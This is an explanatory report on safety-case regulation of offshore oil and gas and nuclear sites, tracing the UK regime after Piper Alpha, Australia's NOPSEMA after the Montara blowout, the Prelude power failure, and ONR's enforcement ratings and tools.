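### The disaster and the Cullen inquiry

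On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The fire then burst gas pipelines between Piper Alpha and other platforms, and 167 men died.

The Department of Energy, which regulated offshore safety at the time, had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The inspectors had missed faults that were easy to find. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) quotes Cullen's explanation that the inspectorate was understaffed and poorly guided. Cullen also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever reveal how well a company managed safety.

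A safety case helps inspectors because the company has to explain how it controls its hazards, and they can compare that explanation with the platform. Cullen recommended that every operator be required to submit one.

The Department of Energy was also the oil industry's sponsor in government, so the same officials were responsible for both encouraging production and keeping it safe. Cullen wanted HSE to take over safety, and the government accepted all of his recommendations. Barrell (1992), who led HSE's offshore work during the change, explained that the new division would deal only with offshore safety and employ its own specialist inspectors.

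### The regulations of 1992, 2005 and 2015

The 1992 regulations made it an offence to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. Operators had to submit a new case every three years, and separate cases for new designs and for combined operations, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform. The regulations specifically required quantified risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill.

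The 2005 regulations replaced the three-yearly submission with one safety case for the installation's whole life. The operator needs HSE's acceptance for any major change and must thoroughly review the case at least every five years. HSE stopped requiring every safety case to include a quantified risk assessment and let operators choose a method and justify it.

HSE also stopped formally assessing designs. Operators now send an early notification of a new design, and HSE can comment on it but does not accept or reject it. HSE acknowledges that the design stage offers the most scope for removing hazards. But the operator may have built much of the platform before HSE can refuse the safety case. ONR tries to prevent this at Hinkley Point C with hold points.

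The operator carries out the five-yearly review itself. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the operator must send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing, and the review team should include people who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. HSE can order an extra review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation. When an operator proposes a major change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that the change affects, so it may never assess the whole case again.

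*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. HSE published a review of the regulations in 2020. The regulations kept the existing rules on acceptance and five-yearly review, but also required operators to cover environmental protection, write a company-wide policy on preventing major accidents, and give workers a confidential way to report concerns. If an operator no longer has the capacity to work safely, the regulator must tell the licensing authority, which must then end the operator's appointment. This had happened once by 2020.

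### What HSE looks for

HSE's inspectors judge safety cases against published principles, as ONR's do. The 2006 edition of HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* contains 36. To win acceptance, an operator has to demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with health and safety law, including when contractors do the work;
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
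- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned the measures needed to control them lawfully.

Two of the principles deal with ways of making a risk look smaller than it is. An operator should not divide a risk into so many parts that each one seems trivial. If workers visit an unattended platform for only a few days a year, the operator should calculate their risk as though they were there all year.

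The offshore industry has typically treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that any worker should face. A worker who faced that risk for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of being killed. The 1 in 1,000 limit is ten times ONR's Basic Safety Level for accidents on a nuclear site, but it covers every cause of death at work, while ONR's covers only radiation from accidents. Even when a risk is below 1 in 1,000, operators must reduce it further if they reasonably can.

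### A production platform's 180 days

Suppose an operator wants to start production on a new gas platform with 80 people on board. A pipeline brings in gas from another field, and an emergency valve should shut off the flow within 30 seconds of a fire. The crew would gather in the temporary refuge, a protected area where they can wait and prepare to evacuate. The operator claims that the refuge will keep them alive for an hour.

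HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021, revised 2022) sets out what happens on each day of the assessment. An assessment manager acts as lead inspector and coordinates the specialists. A case manager oversees the work, and a separate decision maker accepts or rejects the case.

**Days 0 to 30.** HSE briefly reviews the case and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, the assessment manager tells each specialist which parts to examine. Specialists have ten working days to say whether they agree with these instructions. After that, they must keep to the instructions and need not reassess anything HSE has already accepted.

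**Days 16 to 104.** The fire and explosion specialist sees that the refuge will last an hour only if the valve closes. The operator has tested the valve, but not after an explosion. HSE's principles require operators to consider whether emergency equipment will still work after explosion damage, so the specialist writes an "assessment issue". Two managers approve it before it goes to the operator.

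The operator replies with more tests of an undamaged valve, and the specialist returns the answer as inadequate. The operator then considers a blast-proof enclosure for the valve at a cost of £400,000. It estimates that, without the enclosure, an explosion would disable the valve and lead to 20 deaths once in 5,000 years. Over the platform's 25-year life, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 25 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1.

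HSE's 2006 principles value a life at £1 million and treat 6 as the minimum disproportion factor offshore, partly because one accident can kill many people. The operator should therefore be willing to spend at least £600,000 (0.1 lives × £1 million × 6), and has to buy the enclosure.

Between days 85 and 180, the assessment manager checks progress and may need to ask the operator to agree to an extension if answers are late. The specialists finish by day 170, the assessment manager writes a recommendation by day 175, and the decision maker has until day 180 to decide. HSE has separate procedures for finely balanced decisions and for disagreements between specialists. After acceptance, the operator adds the enclosure and its other answers to the safety case.

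Mobile drilling rigs and major changes to existing platforms go through the same steps in 90 days.

### Verifying the equipment

A valve may need to work for 25 years after HSE's specialists accept a safety case's claim about it. Under the operator's verification scheme, an independent person checks whether the valve still works. The operator sets a performance standard, such as a maximum closing time and leak rate, and the verifier might watch a test or examine the maintenance records. HSE's inspectors also visit platforms, but they have many other things to check.

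In HSE's 2020 review, inspectors and some companies said the 2015 regulations had made verification more robust. But HSE (2025) later reported, in findings that dealt at least partly with storage tanks, that verifiers often confirmed only that the operator had done its own checks, not that the equipment was in good condition. Some operators had also failed to tell verifiers about critical defects. A verifier who only reads the operator's test certificate for a valve may repeat the operator's mistake.

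### Accidents and leaks under the regime

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988. In the foreword to the 2006 principles, Taf Powell reported a fall in incidents and said the 1992 regulations had played a significant part in it, though he was then head of HSE's offshore division and was judging a system he ran.

HSE's 2020 review also relied heavily on opinion. It found that 95% of industry respondents, 86% of workers' representatives and 93% of HSE inspectors agreed that the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore, but few of them could have compared it with another system. Respondents did not think the 2015 changes had made workers safer, and some complained that safety cases had become too long to be useful to the workforce.

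Disasters are too rare to show whether the new regime made them less likely. If an accident like Piper Alpha had a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year and the regime made no difference, the chance of having none in the 37 years from 1989 to 2025 would still be (29/30)³⁷, or about 29%.

Leaks of oil and gas happen much more often, and any of the more serious ones could start a major fire. Energy Voice (2020) reported HSE's figures for 2018 and 2019, and HSE counted 91 leaks in 2021. The latest figures, which HSE has not yet validated, come from its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026). Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the industry's trade body, hosts both on its website.

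| Period | Releases | Major releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 100 | 6 |
| 2019 | 126 | At least 3 |
| 2021 | 91 | 0 |
| 2024 | 92 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 0 |
| January to March 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The major release in 2026 was 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. There had been no major releases in the previous six years.

Reported releases fell from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, but most of the fall was in releases that companies reported solely under rules that came from the European directive, which dropped from 30 to 11. Without these, the total fell from 62 to 56. The number of "significant" releases, the class below major, fell more clearly, from 27 to 19. These classes do not depend on size alone. In 2025 a release of 6,890 kilograms of gas counted as minor and one of 0.05 kilograms as significant, unless somebody entered the figures wrongly.

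Even a reliable downward trend would not show that safety cases caused it. Every installation came under the new regime, so there was no comparable group of British platforms without safety cases. The specialist inspectorate arrived at about the same time, and new regulations on fire, explosion and platform design followed in 1995 and 1996. The number of installations also changes, and fewer platforms would probably have fewer leaks under any system. HSE had expected 386 installations to move to the 2015 rules, but only 320 did, because of conditions in the oil and gas market.

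Other measures are less encouraging than the accident record. HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating (HSE, *Process safety leadership of offshore operators*, 2025). Nobody died in 2024, but inspectors rated 30% of the topics they examined that year as poor or worse (Moore, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, 2025). Maintenance was the most common problem. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (OEUK, 2025) reported that the backlog of maintenance hours was still falling, but an RMT union representative complained at a meeting with HSE (2025) that companies were not dealing with their backlogs.

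Workers can also still make the kind of mistake that began the Piper Alpha disaster. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) lists poor isolation, the failure to seal off equipment properly before working on it, as one of the main causes of leaks.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects to asking engineers for such an argument because people who set out to prove a conclusion tend to find evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. Engineers who want to show that the gas platform's valve will close will collect the tests in which it closed. If their job were to find out how the valve could fail, they would be more likely to ask what an explosion would do to it.

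The regulator may not correct this bias. HSE's specialists start from the operator's account, work within agreed instructions and don't have to reassess what HSE has already accepted. If both the operator and HSE missed the risk of an explosion the first time, the mistake could remain in the safety case for years.

Defenders of safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call it a credible criticism, though they reject others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the design. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's after the loss of the Nimrod, and agrees that a good case must also involve looking for danger. In a mailing-list discussion of the *NYTimes* article *The Next Accident Awaits*, an engineer who had worked on a railway safety case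 agreed with Leveson about the bias but considered it a human failing that affects every kind of regulation.

An inspector who checks a platform against a fixed rule can also be biased, but such a rule does not require the company to argue for its own safety. The defenders' better answer is that operators can assign people to attack the case, and that HSE's principles already require a systematic search for hazards, normally with the workforce's help. Both safeguards depend on how well the operator and HSE do the work, which outsiders can seldom see.

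### Steinzor on secrecy and the regulator's capacity

After Deepwater Horizon, some experts wanted the United States to copy the British system. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, objected that operators and regulators keep safety cases confidential, and that even workers' representatives can see a complete one only in limited circumstances. Academics and campaigners therefore cannot check whether HSE was right to accept a case. HSE publishes its principles and the templates its specialists use, so outsiders can see what it asks operators but not how they answer. ONR's published assessment reports, even with parts blacked out, allow much closer scrutiny.

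Steinzor also doubted that a regulator could make the system work without many more staff. The United States had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, or roughly 64 each. One consultant estimated that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is 390 to 610 pages long. At 500 pages per facility, each American inspector would have had about 32,000 pages to assess, besides visiting the facilities. Cullen had already found that a shortage of inspectors weakened the old British system.

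Some of Steinzor's other criticisms are weaker. The article's summary says British operators need spend no more than about $1.5 million to save a life. That is roughly HSE's £1 million value of a life, but it omits the disproportion factor, which raises the figure to at least £6 million. Steinzor also found that injury rates among drilling workers in American and European waters differed less than the British system's reputation suggested. But companies reported these figures voluntarily, nobody audited them, and, as Steinzor acknowledged, minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

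Steinzor found better evidence in HSE's own inspections. HSE examined about 100 installations in a programme it reported on in 2007. By Steinzor's account, the plant was in poor physical condition on more than half of them. The ventilation systems that should keep smoke and gas out of the temporary refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Some operators used the same performance standards on every platform, even though the equipment differed.

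The faulty platforms were operating under safety cases that HSE had accepted. An operator can describe a refuge well in its safety case while the refuge's ventilation system rusts. In the regime's favour, HSE's inspectors found these faults and published them, and an independent panel under Professor Geoffrey Maitland, which reviewed the British system after Deepwater Horizon, judged it robust and effective on the whole.

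## Australia from the Montara blowout to NOPSEMA

In 2009 a national authority regulated the health and safety of people on Australia's offshore rigs and platforms, while state and territory departments approved the wells. That August a well at the Montara oilfield, about 250 kilometres off the north-west coast, began leaking oil and gas into the Timor Sea and continued for just over ten weeks. It was the worst blowout in the Australian offshore industry's history, and it led the government to make one regulator, NOPSEMA, responsible for health and safety, wells and the environment.

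### How the Montara well lost its barriers

Oil and gas under pressure will rise through a well unless something blocks them, so companies keep at least one spare barrier in each well. PTTEP Australasia, which operated Montara, relied on cement at the bottom of the well's steel lining, with two caps higher up as a backup.

The government appointed David Borthwick to lead an inquiry. Borthwick (2010) concluded in the *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* that the company had not properly tested any of the well's barriers. The cementing had gone badly in March 2009, when seals and valves failed and fluid rushed in unexpectedly. The company's own standards required a pressure test of the cement, but nobody carried one out. The crew installed only one of the two caps and did not test it. The manufacturer told the inquiry that it had never intended the caps to hold back an uncontrolled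 release.

The drilling rig, the West Atlas, left to do other work and returned in August. The crew then found that the missing cap had let part of the steel lining corrode, and they removed the other cap to clean the lining. A manager decided not to put that cap back. Under the company's plan, the well would have stood open for four or five days with only the untested cement to protect it. It blew out after 15 hours, and the column of oil and gas hit the underside of the rig.

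### What the Northern Territory approved

The Northern Territory's Department of Resources regulated the Montara well under powers delegated by the federal government. In July 2009 it approved the drilling programme for the next phase of work. Borthwick concluded that the department should have refused because the programme did not reflect sensible oilfield practice.

PTTEP Australasia's plan for managing its wells was also inadequate. The company was drilling in batches, which meant the rig did some work on one well, moved to another and came back later. The plan was generic and did not properly cover the risks to a well while the rig was away.

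Borthwick criticised the department's "minimalist approach", which gave it little chance of discovering the company's poor practices. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, quotes evidence about this approach from one of the department's officials, a Mr Marozzi. The inquiry's questioner suggested that how a company drills is often as important as what it drills. Marozzi disagreed, saying that in many cases it "doesn't really matter how it is done" to the regulator.

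The method did matter at Montara, because a programme that listed cement and two caps could look sound on paper. To find the problem, an official would have had to ask for the pressure test result, or read the company's daily drilling report and recognise the signs of a failed cement job. Borthwick mainly criticised a lack of diligence, but a diligent official who knew little about drilling could have read the same report without seeing anything wrong.

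The department had a partial defence. Borthwick accepted that the well control practices it had approved would probably have prevented the blowout if the company had followed them. The Northern Territory Government's *Northern Territory Submissions on Chapter 3 of the Draft Report* (2010) complained that a draft finding against the territory was too broad to identify any particular failing. Martin Ferguson, the federal resources minister, thought the rules were good and, in a press release carried by Scoop, blamed both the company and the department for not following them. These arguments defend what the department approved better than what it did afterwards, since a rule about testing barriers protects nobody if neither the company nor the regulator checks that the tests are done.

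### From a divided system to NOPSEMA

The national regulator at the time, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA), could assess the safety case for a rig, but the territory was responsible for the integrity of the well underneath. This division made little sense on the West Atlas, because a failed well could kill the workers NOPSA was there to protect.

Ferguson (2010) told parliament in *Montara Ferguson ministerial statement* that the inquiry wanted the government to at least pursue an existing proposal for a single national regulator. NOPSEMA replaced NOPSA in January 2012. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Montara Commission of Inquiry*, the government accepted and implemented 92 of the inquiry's 105 recommendations.

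A company that wants to drill now needs NOPSEMA to accept three documents: a safety case for the rig, a well operations management plan, and an environment plan. NOPSEMA also checks wells after accepting the plans and carried out 36 well integrity inspections in 2025.

### What a safety case must contain

The Australian Government made the current rules, the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, in December 2024, and they replaced the 2009 regulations on 12 June 2025. According to NOPSEMA's *Information Session*, any safety case under assessment on or after that date has to meet the new content requirements. Cases that NOPSEMA had already accepted stayed in force. An amended version dates from 31 March 2026.

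As made in 2024, the regulations require three main parts:

- **A description of the facility**, including its layout, its activities and its safety controls. The operator must identify which controls are critical to safety.
- **A formal safety assessment**, which covers events that could kill several people. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause one, assess how likely it is and what it would do, and identify the controls needed to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
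- **A safety management system**, which covers all risks to people on or near the facility, including ordinary injuries. It must provide for inspecting, testing and maintaining the equipment that controls those risks.

The regulations add many specific requirements. The operator must analyse fires, explosions and escape routes, name the positions that will take command in an emergency, and provide adequate back-up power, lighting, alarms and emergency shutdown. These rules are more detailed than a purely goal-setting system would need, but they mostly leave the engineering to the operator, who can choose, for example, how many generators to install for back-up power.

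The operator must show with documents that it consulted the workforce effectively when it wrote or revised the safety case. It must keep a copy where anyone on the facility can read it. According to Steinzor, British workers have weaker access to safety cases.

### Validators and early comments on a design

When NOPSEMA requires an independent validation, the operator must satisfy the regulator that each validator had the competence, ability and access to data to reach an independent opinion. The validator must establish that the design, construction and installation will protect people and are consistent with the formal safety assessment. If NOPSEMA finishes its own assessment and does not receive a proper validation within 60 days, it will ordinarily reject the safety case.

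The 2024 regulations also introduced a design notification for new production facilities. Before construction begins, the company must describe its chosen design, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. NOPSEMA has 90 days to comment, not counting time it spends waiting for further information. Its comments have a formal effect that HSE's comments on early designs lack, because NOPSEMA can accept the eventual safety case only if it is satisfied that the design has adequately dealt with them.

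An operator needs no Australian safety case to build a facility outside Commonwealth waters, such as in a foreign shipyard. A floating plant can therefore be nearly complete before NOPSEMA decides whether to accept its safety case. The notification partly fills this gap by giving NOPSEMA an earlier chance to object, but NOPSEMA has no hold points in the shipyard like ONR's at Hinkley Point C.

### The test for acceptance

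NOPSEMA must accept a safety case if it is appropriate to the facility and its activities and meets the requirements for its contents and for any validation or design notification. An assessor cannot refuse a safety case just because they would have preferred another design. But the safety case must identify the controls needed to reduce major risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so the assessor still has to judge whether the operator has identified enough of them.

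Acceptance of a safety case does not reduce the operator's legal duties. If a facility turns out to be dangerous, the operator cannot defend itself by showing that it fully followed a safety case NOPSEMA had accepted.

The *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) sets out NOPSEMA's method. Assessors always examine some subjects in detail, including the formal safety assessment and the consultation with workers. For new cases and five-yearly revisions, they normally also choose three or more topics to examine in depth, at least two of which should concern specific major accidents where possible. In choosing topics, they consider the level of risk, uncertainty, new technology and the results of earlier inspections.

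NOPSEMA generally assumes that the information in a safety case is correct. Suppose an operator writes that its emergency generator starts within 45 seconds. The assessor would ask whether 45 seconds is fast enough, but would not normally ask for proof that the generator can do it. An ONR inspector taking a "deep thin slice" would look for the original test.

The assumption saves time, and NOPSEMA's inspectors can test the generator when they visit. It works less well if the operator is mistaken about its own plant, because the safety case may still be consistent and complete, and the assessor may have no reason to doubt it.

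### Deadlines, questions and second chances

NOPSEMA has less time for a revised case than for a new one:

| | New safety case | Revised safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Time for NOPSEMA to decide, or to set a new timetable | 90 days | 30 days |
| Usual limit on requests for more information | 2 | 1 |
| Least time the operator gets to answer each request | 30 days | 10 days |
| Usual time allowed to change and resubmit a failing case | Up to 180 days | Up to 180 days |

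Two requests about a new case can take up 60 of the 90 days, leaving assessors at most 30 days when they aren't waiting for an answer. They can keep working on other parts of the case while they wait.

NOPSEMA deliberately limits how many times it asks an operator for more information. If the operator still cannot explain something after two attempts, NOPSEMA's policy is generally to move towards rejection. An assessor who cannot reach a decision should normally take that as a sign that the safety case is poor, and propose rejecting it by the deadline instead of asking for more.

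Before NOPSEMA rejects a case, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it. The 90 days then start again. An operator that used every day could wait 90 + 180 + 90 = 360 days for a final rejection of a new case, even if NOPSEMA needed no extensions. The operator may then submit another case.

NOPSEMA can also accept a case for only some stages of a facility's life, such as installation but not operation. The regulations let it attach limits or conditions, but its policy is to do so only in exceptional circumstances and with the chief executive's agreement. An assessor who thinks a case needs conditions should normally reject it.

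This policy gives operators a strong reason to finish their work before they apply. It would work badly for a plant like Hunterston B, which ONR allowed to run for only a few months at a time. NOPSEMA could do something similar, but only as an exception.

### Revising an accepted case

Operators must submit a revised safety case every five years, even if they have made other revisions in the meantime, and must explain in it how they will keep their safety controls working. NOPSEMA assesses the revision and can reject it, whereas HSE receives only a summary of a British operator's own review.

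Some changes require an earlier revision, including a planned modification that the current case does not adequately cover, a significant increase in risk, technical knowledge that has become outdated, and the loss of a safety-critical control. NOPSEMA can also ask for a revision. It mainly assesses the reason for the revision and does not usually reassess the whole case.

If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the previous safety case remains in force. This is sensible when an operator has asked to do something new, because it can carry on as before. It is less reassuring when the operator had to revise the case because it was out of date. NOPSEMA must then consider withdrawing its acceptance of the old case, and must give at least 30 days' notice before doing so.

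### How many cases NOPSEMA accepts

The figures below combine NOPSEMA's *Annual Tables 2025*, *Quarterly Tables 2025* and *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*. They cover new and revised safety cases. Some decisions concern cases from the year before.

| Year | Submitted | Decided | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68 | 67 | 56 | 84% |
| 2022 | 99 | 78 | 62 | 79% |
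| 2023 | 98 | 114 | 95 | 83% |
| 2024 | 97 | 91 | 73 | 80% |
| 2025 | 109 | 113 | 93 | 82% |

The annual tables list five fewer decisions for 2025 than the quarterly tables, but the quarterly figures match the number of acceptances in the performance report. NOPSEMA attributes the rise in acceptances that year to companies bringing drilling rigs to Australia to drill new wells and seal old ones.

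About one safety case in five fails, so acceptance is not a formality. But of the 20 that failed in 2025, 18 were revisions and two were new. A failed revision leaves the old safety case in force, so most of these decisions would not by themselves have stopped a facility from operating. The true failure rate could be higher than the table shows, because NOPSEMA leaves out cases that operators recalled before a decision.

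NOPSEMA met its deadline for every safety case in 2025, but it can do so by telling the operator that it needs longer and proposing a new timetable. It judges timeliness by the first notification, and the tables give no average time to a final decision.

### Three days without reliable power on Prelude

Shell owns and operates Prelude, a floating plant that cools natural gas into a liquid. It is moored 475 kilometres from Broome in Western Australia and can produce 3.6 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year. The crew has to control the temperature and pressure of the storage tanks at all times, so they cannot switch everything off and wait for help.

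At about 10.40 pm on 2 December 2021, a detector picked up smoke in a room housing a battery-backed power supply. There were 293 people on board. The crew began an emergency shutdown, but a more drastic shutdown occurred during it and the whole plant lost power. The first diesel generator started within an hour and a second within three hours, but the power kept failing for the next three days.

NOPSEMA investigated. Its inspectors, who reached Prelude on 9 December, reported how one failure had led to others:

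- **Communications.** For a time, the crew could reach the shore only by relaying radio messages through nearby ships. On 4 December helicopters on their way to Prelude had to turn back because of another power failure.
- **Information.** The crew could not open drawings and other key documents, and had to rely on memory. They also had to read the pressure in the storage tanks by hand.
- **Living conditions.** Workers said the living quarters reached 40 to 45°C. Medics treated seven people for heat-related illness, and gave four of them intravenous fluids. Some people worked shifts of more than 30 hours.
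- **The structure.** Without heating, the extremely cold gas in the tanks began to chill the structure around them, which could have led to a catastrophic failure.

Shell took about half the people off by ship and helicopter, and restored all essential services on the afternoon of 5 December. The inspectors thought the crew had responded well to the smoke and had reduced the risk of a major accident by deciding early to shut down and depressurise the plant.

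### What acceptance had and had not guaranteed

NOPSEMA had accepted Prelude's safety case. The case is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long Shell assumed a blackout might last or how many systems it assumed might fail together. But the 2009 regulations, like the present ones, required adequate provision for back-up power, lighting, alarms and emergency shutdown, so NOPSEMA must have been satisfied with what Shell wrote about them.

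Prelude had back-up generators, but Shell did not understand well enough how they depended on other equipment. For example, the pumps that supplied fuel to the emergency generators ran on power from a separate set of diesel generators. If that set failed, the emergency generators could run out of fuel. A safety case could list both sets accurately and still give a reader too much confidence in them. HSE had found a similar weakness in the UK EPR's two linked computer systems.

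The inspectors also thought some instructions for restarting equipment after a blackout were inadequate. The crew had to rely on manufacturers' experts who happened to be on board. An assessor reading the safety case could have learned that the instructions existed, but only a realistic test would have shown whether the crew could follow them in the dark and without their usual computers.

Prelude had lost power before. NOPSEMA's *Notifiable incident* describes a blackout in 2018, when a boiler ran out of fuel while engineers were commissioning the plant. During another power loss at that stage, a firefighting nozzle released water without the foam it should have contained, according to NOPSEMA's *RMS extract Prelude FLNG Incident notification 5524* (2021). In February 2020 all the generating systems failed, and some of the crew had to leave.

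Production was still shut down that June. S&P Global Platts reported that Shell would not need NOPSEMA's approval to restart, because the regulator had not ordered the shutdown. A NOPSEMA spokeswoman said that the accepted safety case already dealt with such matters. The next blackout came 22 months after the one in February 2020, and NOPSEMA's inspectors then concluded that the reliability of the power system was "inadequately understood".

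Here NOPSEMA had relied too much on its earlier acceptance of the safety case. Acceptance allowed Shell to operate as its safety case described. It could not show that the description of the power system was correct, or that it was still correct after the plant had repeatedly behaved in ways Shell did not expect.

Other operators' controls also fail, and in 2025 companies reported 209 instances in which a safety-critical control was damaged, lost or removed. The facilities involved generally operate under accepted safety cases, so NOPSEMA can use the reports to find where those safety cases may be wrong.

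### What Shell had to show before restarting

On 23 December 2021 NOPSEMA issued a formal order, published as NOPSEMA's *Direction* (2021). Shell had to:

1. review the events of 2 to 6 December, including the issues that NOPSEMA's inspectors had found;
2. write a plan and schedule for all the necessary corrections;
3. demonstrate to NOPSEMA's satisfaction, before producing any more oil or gas, that Prelude could safely recover essential power and services after a blackout, and that its safety systems would protect the people on board;
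4. report on its progress with the review and the plan every month from March 2022, until it had satisfied NOPSEMA on the third point.

The third requirement was effectively a hold point, though it was not called one. Shell had to demonstrate that the plant could recover from a blackout, and NOPSEMA left it to work out how. Shell did not have to prove that another blackout would not happen, which was reasonable because the inspectors considered another total blackout foreseeable.

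But Shell did not have to finish every correction before restarting. Once it had satisfied NOPSEMA about recovery, it no longer even had to send the monthly reports the order required.

NOPSEMA closed the order in March 2022, according to Offshore Engineer's *Shell Gets Approval to Restart Production from Prelude FLNG*. The first cargo left on 10 April, as JPT's *Shell Restarts Prelude FLNG Project* reported. Gas prices were very high during the shutdown, which lasted about four months, so Shell had a strong commercial reason to satisfy NOPSEMA quickly.

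Irina Woodhead, a former Shell safety engineer in a legal dispute with the company over her dismissal, obtained the investigation report in 2025 through a freedom of information request. She argued in Energy News Bulletin's *Whistleblower accuses regulator of failing to investigate Shell Prelude power failure* that NOPSEMA had let Shell restart without properly investigating the blackout. Shell replied that it had complied with NOPSEMA's directions and that the two investigations had comprehensively resolved the causes. NOPSEMA also rejected the criticism, according to the Bulletin's *NOPSEMA defends Shell Prelude oversight as transparency concerns grow*.

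Woodhead is right that the report does not explain what caused the blackout. The inspectors had to finish their investigation quickly, so they expressly left out root causes and recommended that NOPSEMA consider further investigations. NOPSEMA instead ordered Shell to carry out a review and present the findings. This follows the principle that the operator is responsible for understanding its own plant, but the inspectors had just concluded that Shell did not understand it well enough. They had also criticised Shell's draft plan for its internal investigation for leaving out important lessons, such as those from the loss of documents and communications.

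NOPSEMA could still have examined Shell's findings thoroughly before it closed the order, but outsiders would need to see those findings and NOPSEMA's assessment of them to know whether it did.

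## Enforcement when a safety case falls short

NOPSEMA formally ordered Shell to keep Prelude shut down until the company had shown that the plant could recover from a blackout. ONR and HSE have similar powers in Britain, but they usually start with milder steps, such as a meeting or a letter.

### Green, amber and red ratings

When an ONR inspector assesses a safety case for a formal permission, the rating largely determines what ONR does next. Dallas sets out the usual responses:

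| Rating | What the inspector found | What ONR does | Regulatory issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no formal action | The case generally meets relevant good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | Recommends permission and gives advice where useful | Level 4, if needed |
| Amber: seek improvement | A significant shortfall, or a systematic failure in the case or the licensee's arrangements for producing it | Raises the problem with the licensee, considers withholding permission and decides whether to take enforcement action | Level 3 or above |
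| Red: demand improvement | A major failure that needs prompt action, or a failure to deliver improvements that ONR has already demanded | Withholds permission, or orders a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation | Level 1 or 2 |

The last column refers to ONR's database of regulatory issues, where inspectors track a problem until the licensee has dealt with it. Level 1 is the most serious.

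Withholding permission works well when a company wants to do something new. ONR gave a red rating in its *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd*, which concerned the licence for Sizewell C. There was no plant to shut down, so ONR could wait. The company applied in June 2020. ONR reported on the application in July 2022, assessed it again in 2024 and granted the licence in May 2024, though the red rating may not have been the only cause of the delay.

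A plant that is already running may not need any new permission that ONR could withhold, so ONR has to order it to stop. Licence condition 31 lets ONR direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart it.

For a running reactor, an amber rating can therefore lead to a letter and a red rating to a shutdown. At an assumed price of £70 per megawatt-hour, a 1,200-megawatt reactor earns about £2 million a day (1,200 × 24 × £70). The threat of losing that income gives the licensee a strong reason to cooperate, but it may also make an inspector hesitate to choose red.

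ONR also wants the licensee to find out why a poor case got through its own checks. *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), ONR's guide to the licence condition on producing safety cases, tells inspectors to treat a significant problem in a finished case as a sign that the licensee's arrangements for producing and checking cases are faulty. If the licensee corrects only that case, the next one may have the same fault. Likely causes of such problems include tight deadlines, too few qualified staff and bonus schemes that reward speed.

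### How the enforcement management model works

Inspectors decide how strongly to respond to an amber or red case using ONR's enforcement management model, which follows HSE's. They estimate the actual risk, based on what they have found, and the risk that would remain if the dutyholder complied with the law. The difference is the risk gap, which they grade in broad bands up to "extreme".

The response also depends on how clear the standard is. For example, British regulations require a competent person to examine most lifting equipment thoroughly at least once a year. A licensee that misses this examination for the crane that lifts its flasks of spent fuel has broken a defined rule and can hardly claim that it did not know about it. If the crane instead lacks an emergency brake that a few other licensees have fitted, the risk gap might be just as large, but the inspector has to work out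 from general duties that the brake is necessary. Under the model, the missed examination would normally lead to a stronger response.

The inspector then considers the dutyholder's record, including earlier warnings and any money it saved by breaking the law. A poor record can raise the response from a letter to a notice, or from a notice to prosecution. Finally, the inspector and a manager check that the proposed action would serve the public interest.

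Some failures mainly concern paperwork, such as a missing risk assessment. Under the model, inspectors judge these separately, by how far the dutyholder has departed from its legal duties, because they may be unable to show that the failure puts anyone in greater danger.

An inspector needs to know the actual risk to measure the gap, but a poor safety case may leave both the inspector and the licensee unsure what that risk is.

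### Letters, notices and prosecution

An enforcement letter sets out what the dutyholder has done wrong and what it must put right. Ignoring the letter is not an offence in itself, although the underlying breach may be. An improvement notice identifies the breach and sets a deadline for correcting it, and ignoring the notice is an offence. If an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity immediately.

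ONR served two improvement notices on EDF and two on its contractor, Trillium Flow Services, after workers at Torness may have breathed in asbestos while overhauling a steam valve in March 2026. ONR then gave both companies more time because they had made progress (*Extensions to improvement notices following asbestos shortfalls at Torness*, 2026). EDF now has until January 2027 to comply with the notice requiring a written plan of where asbestos is or may be.

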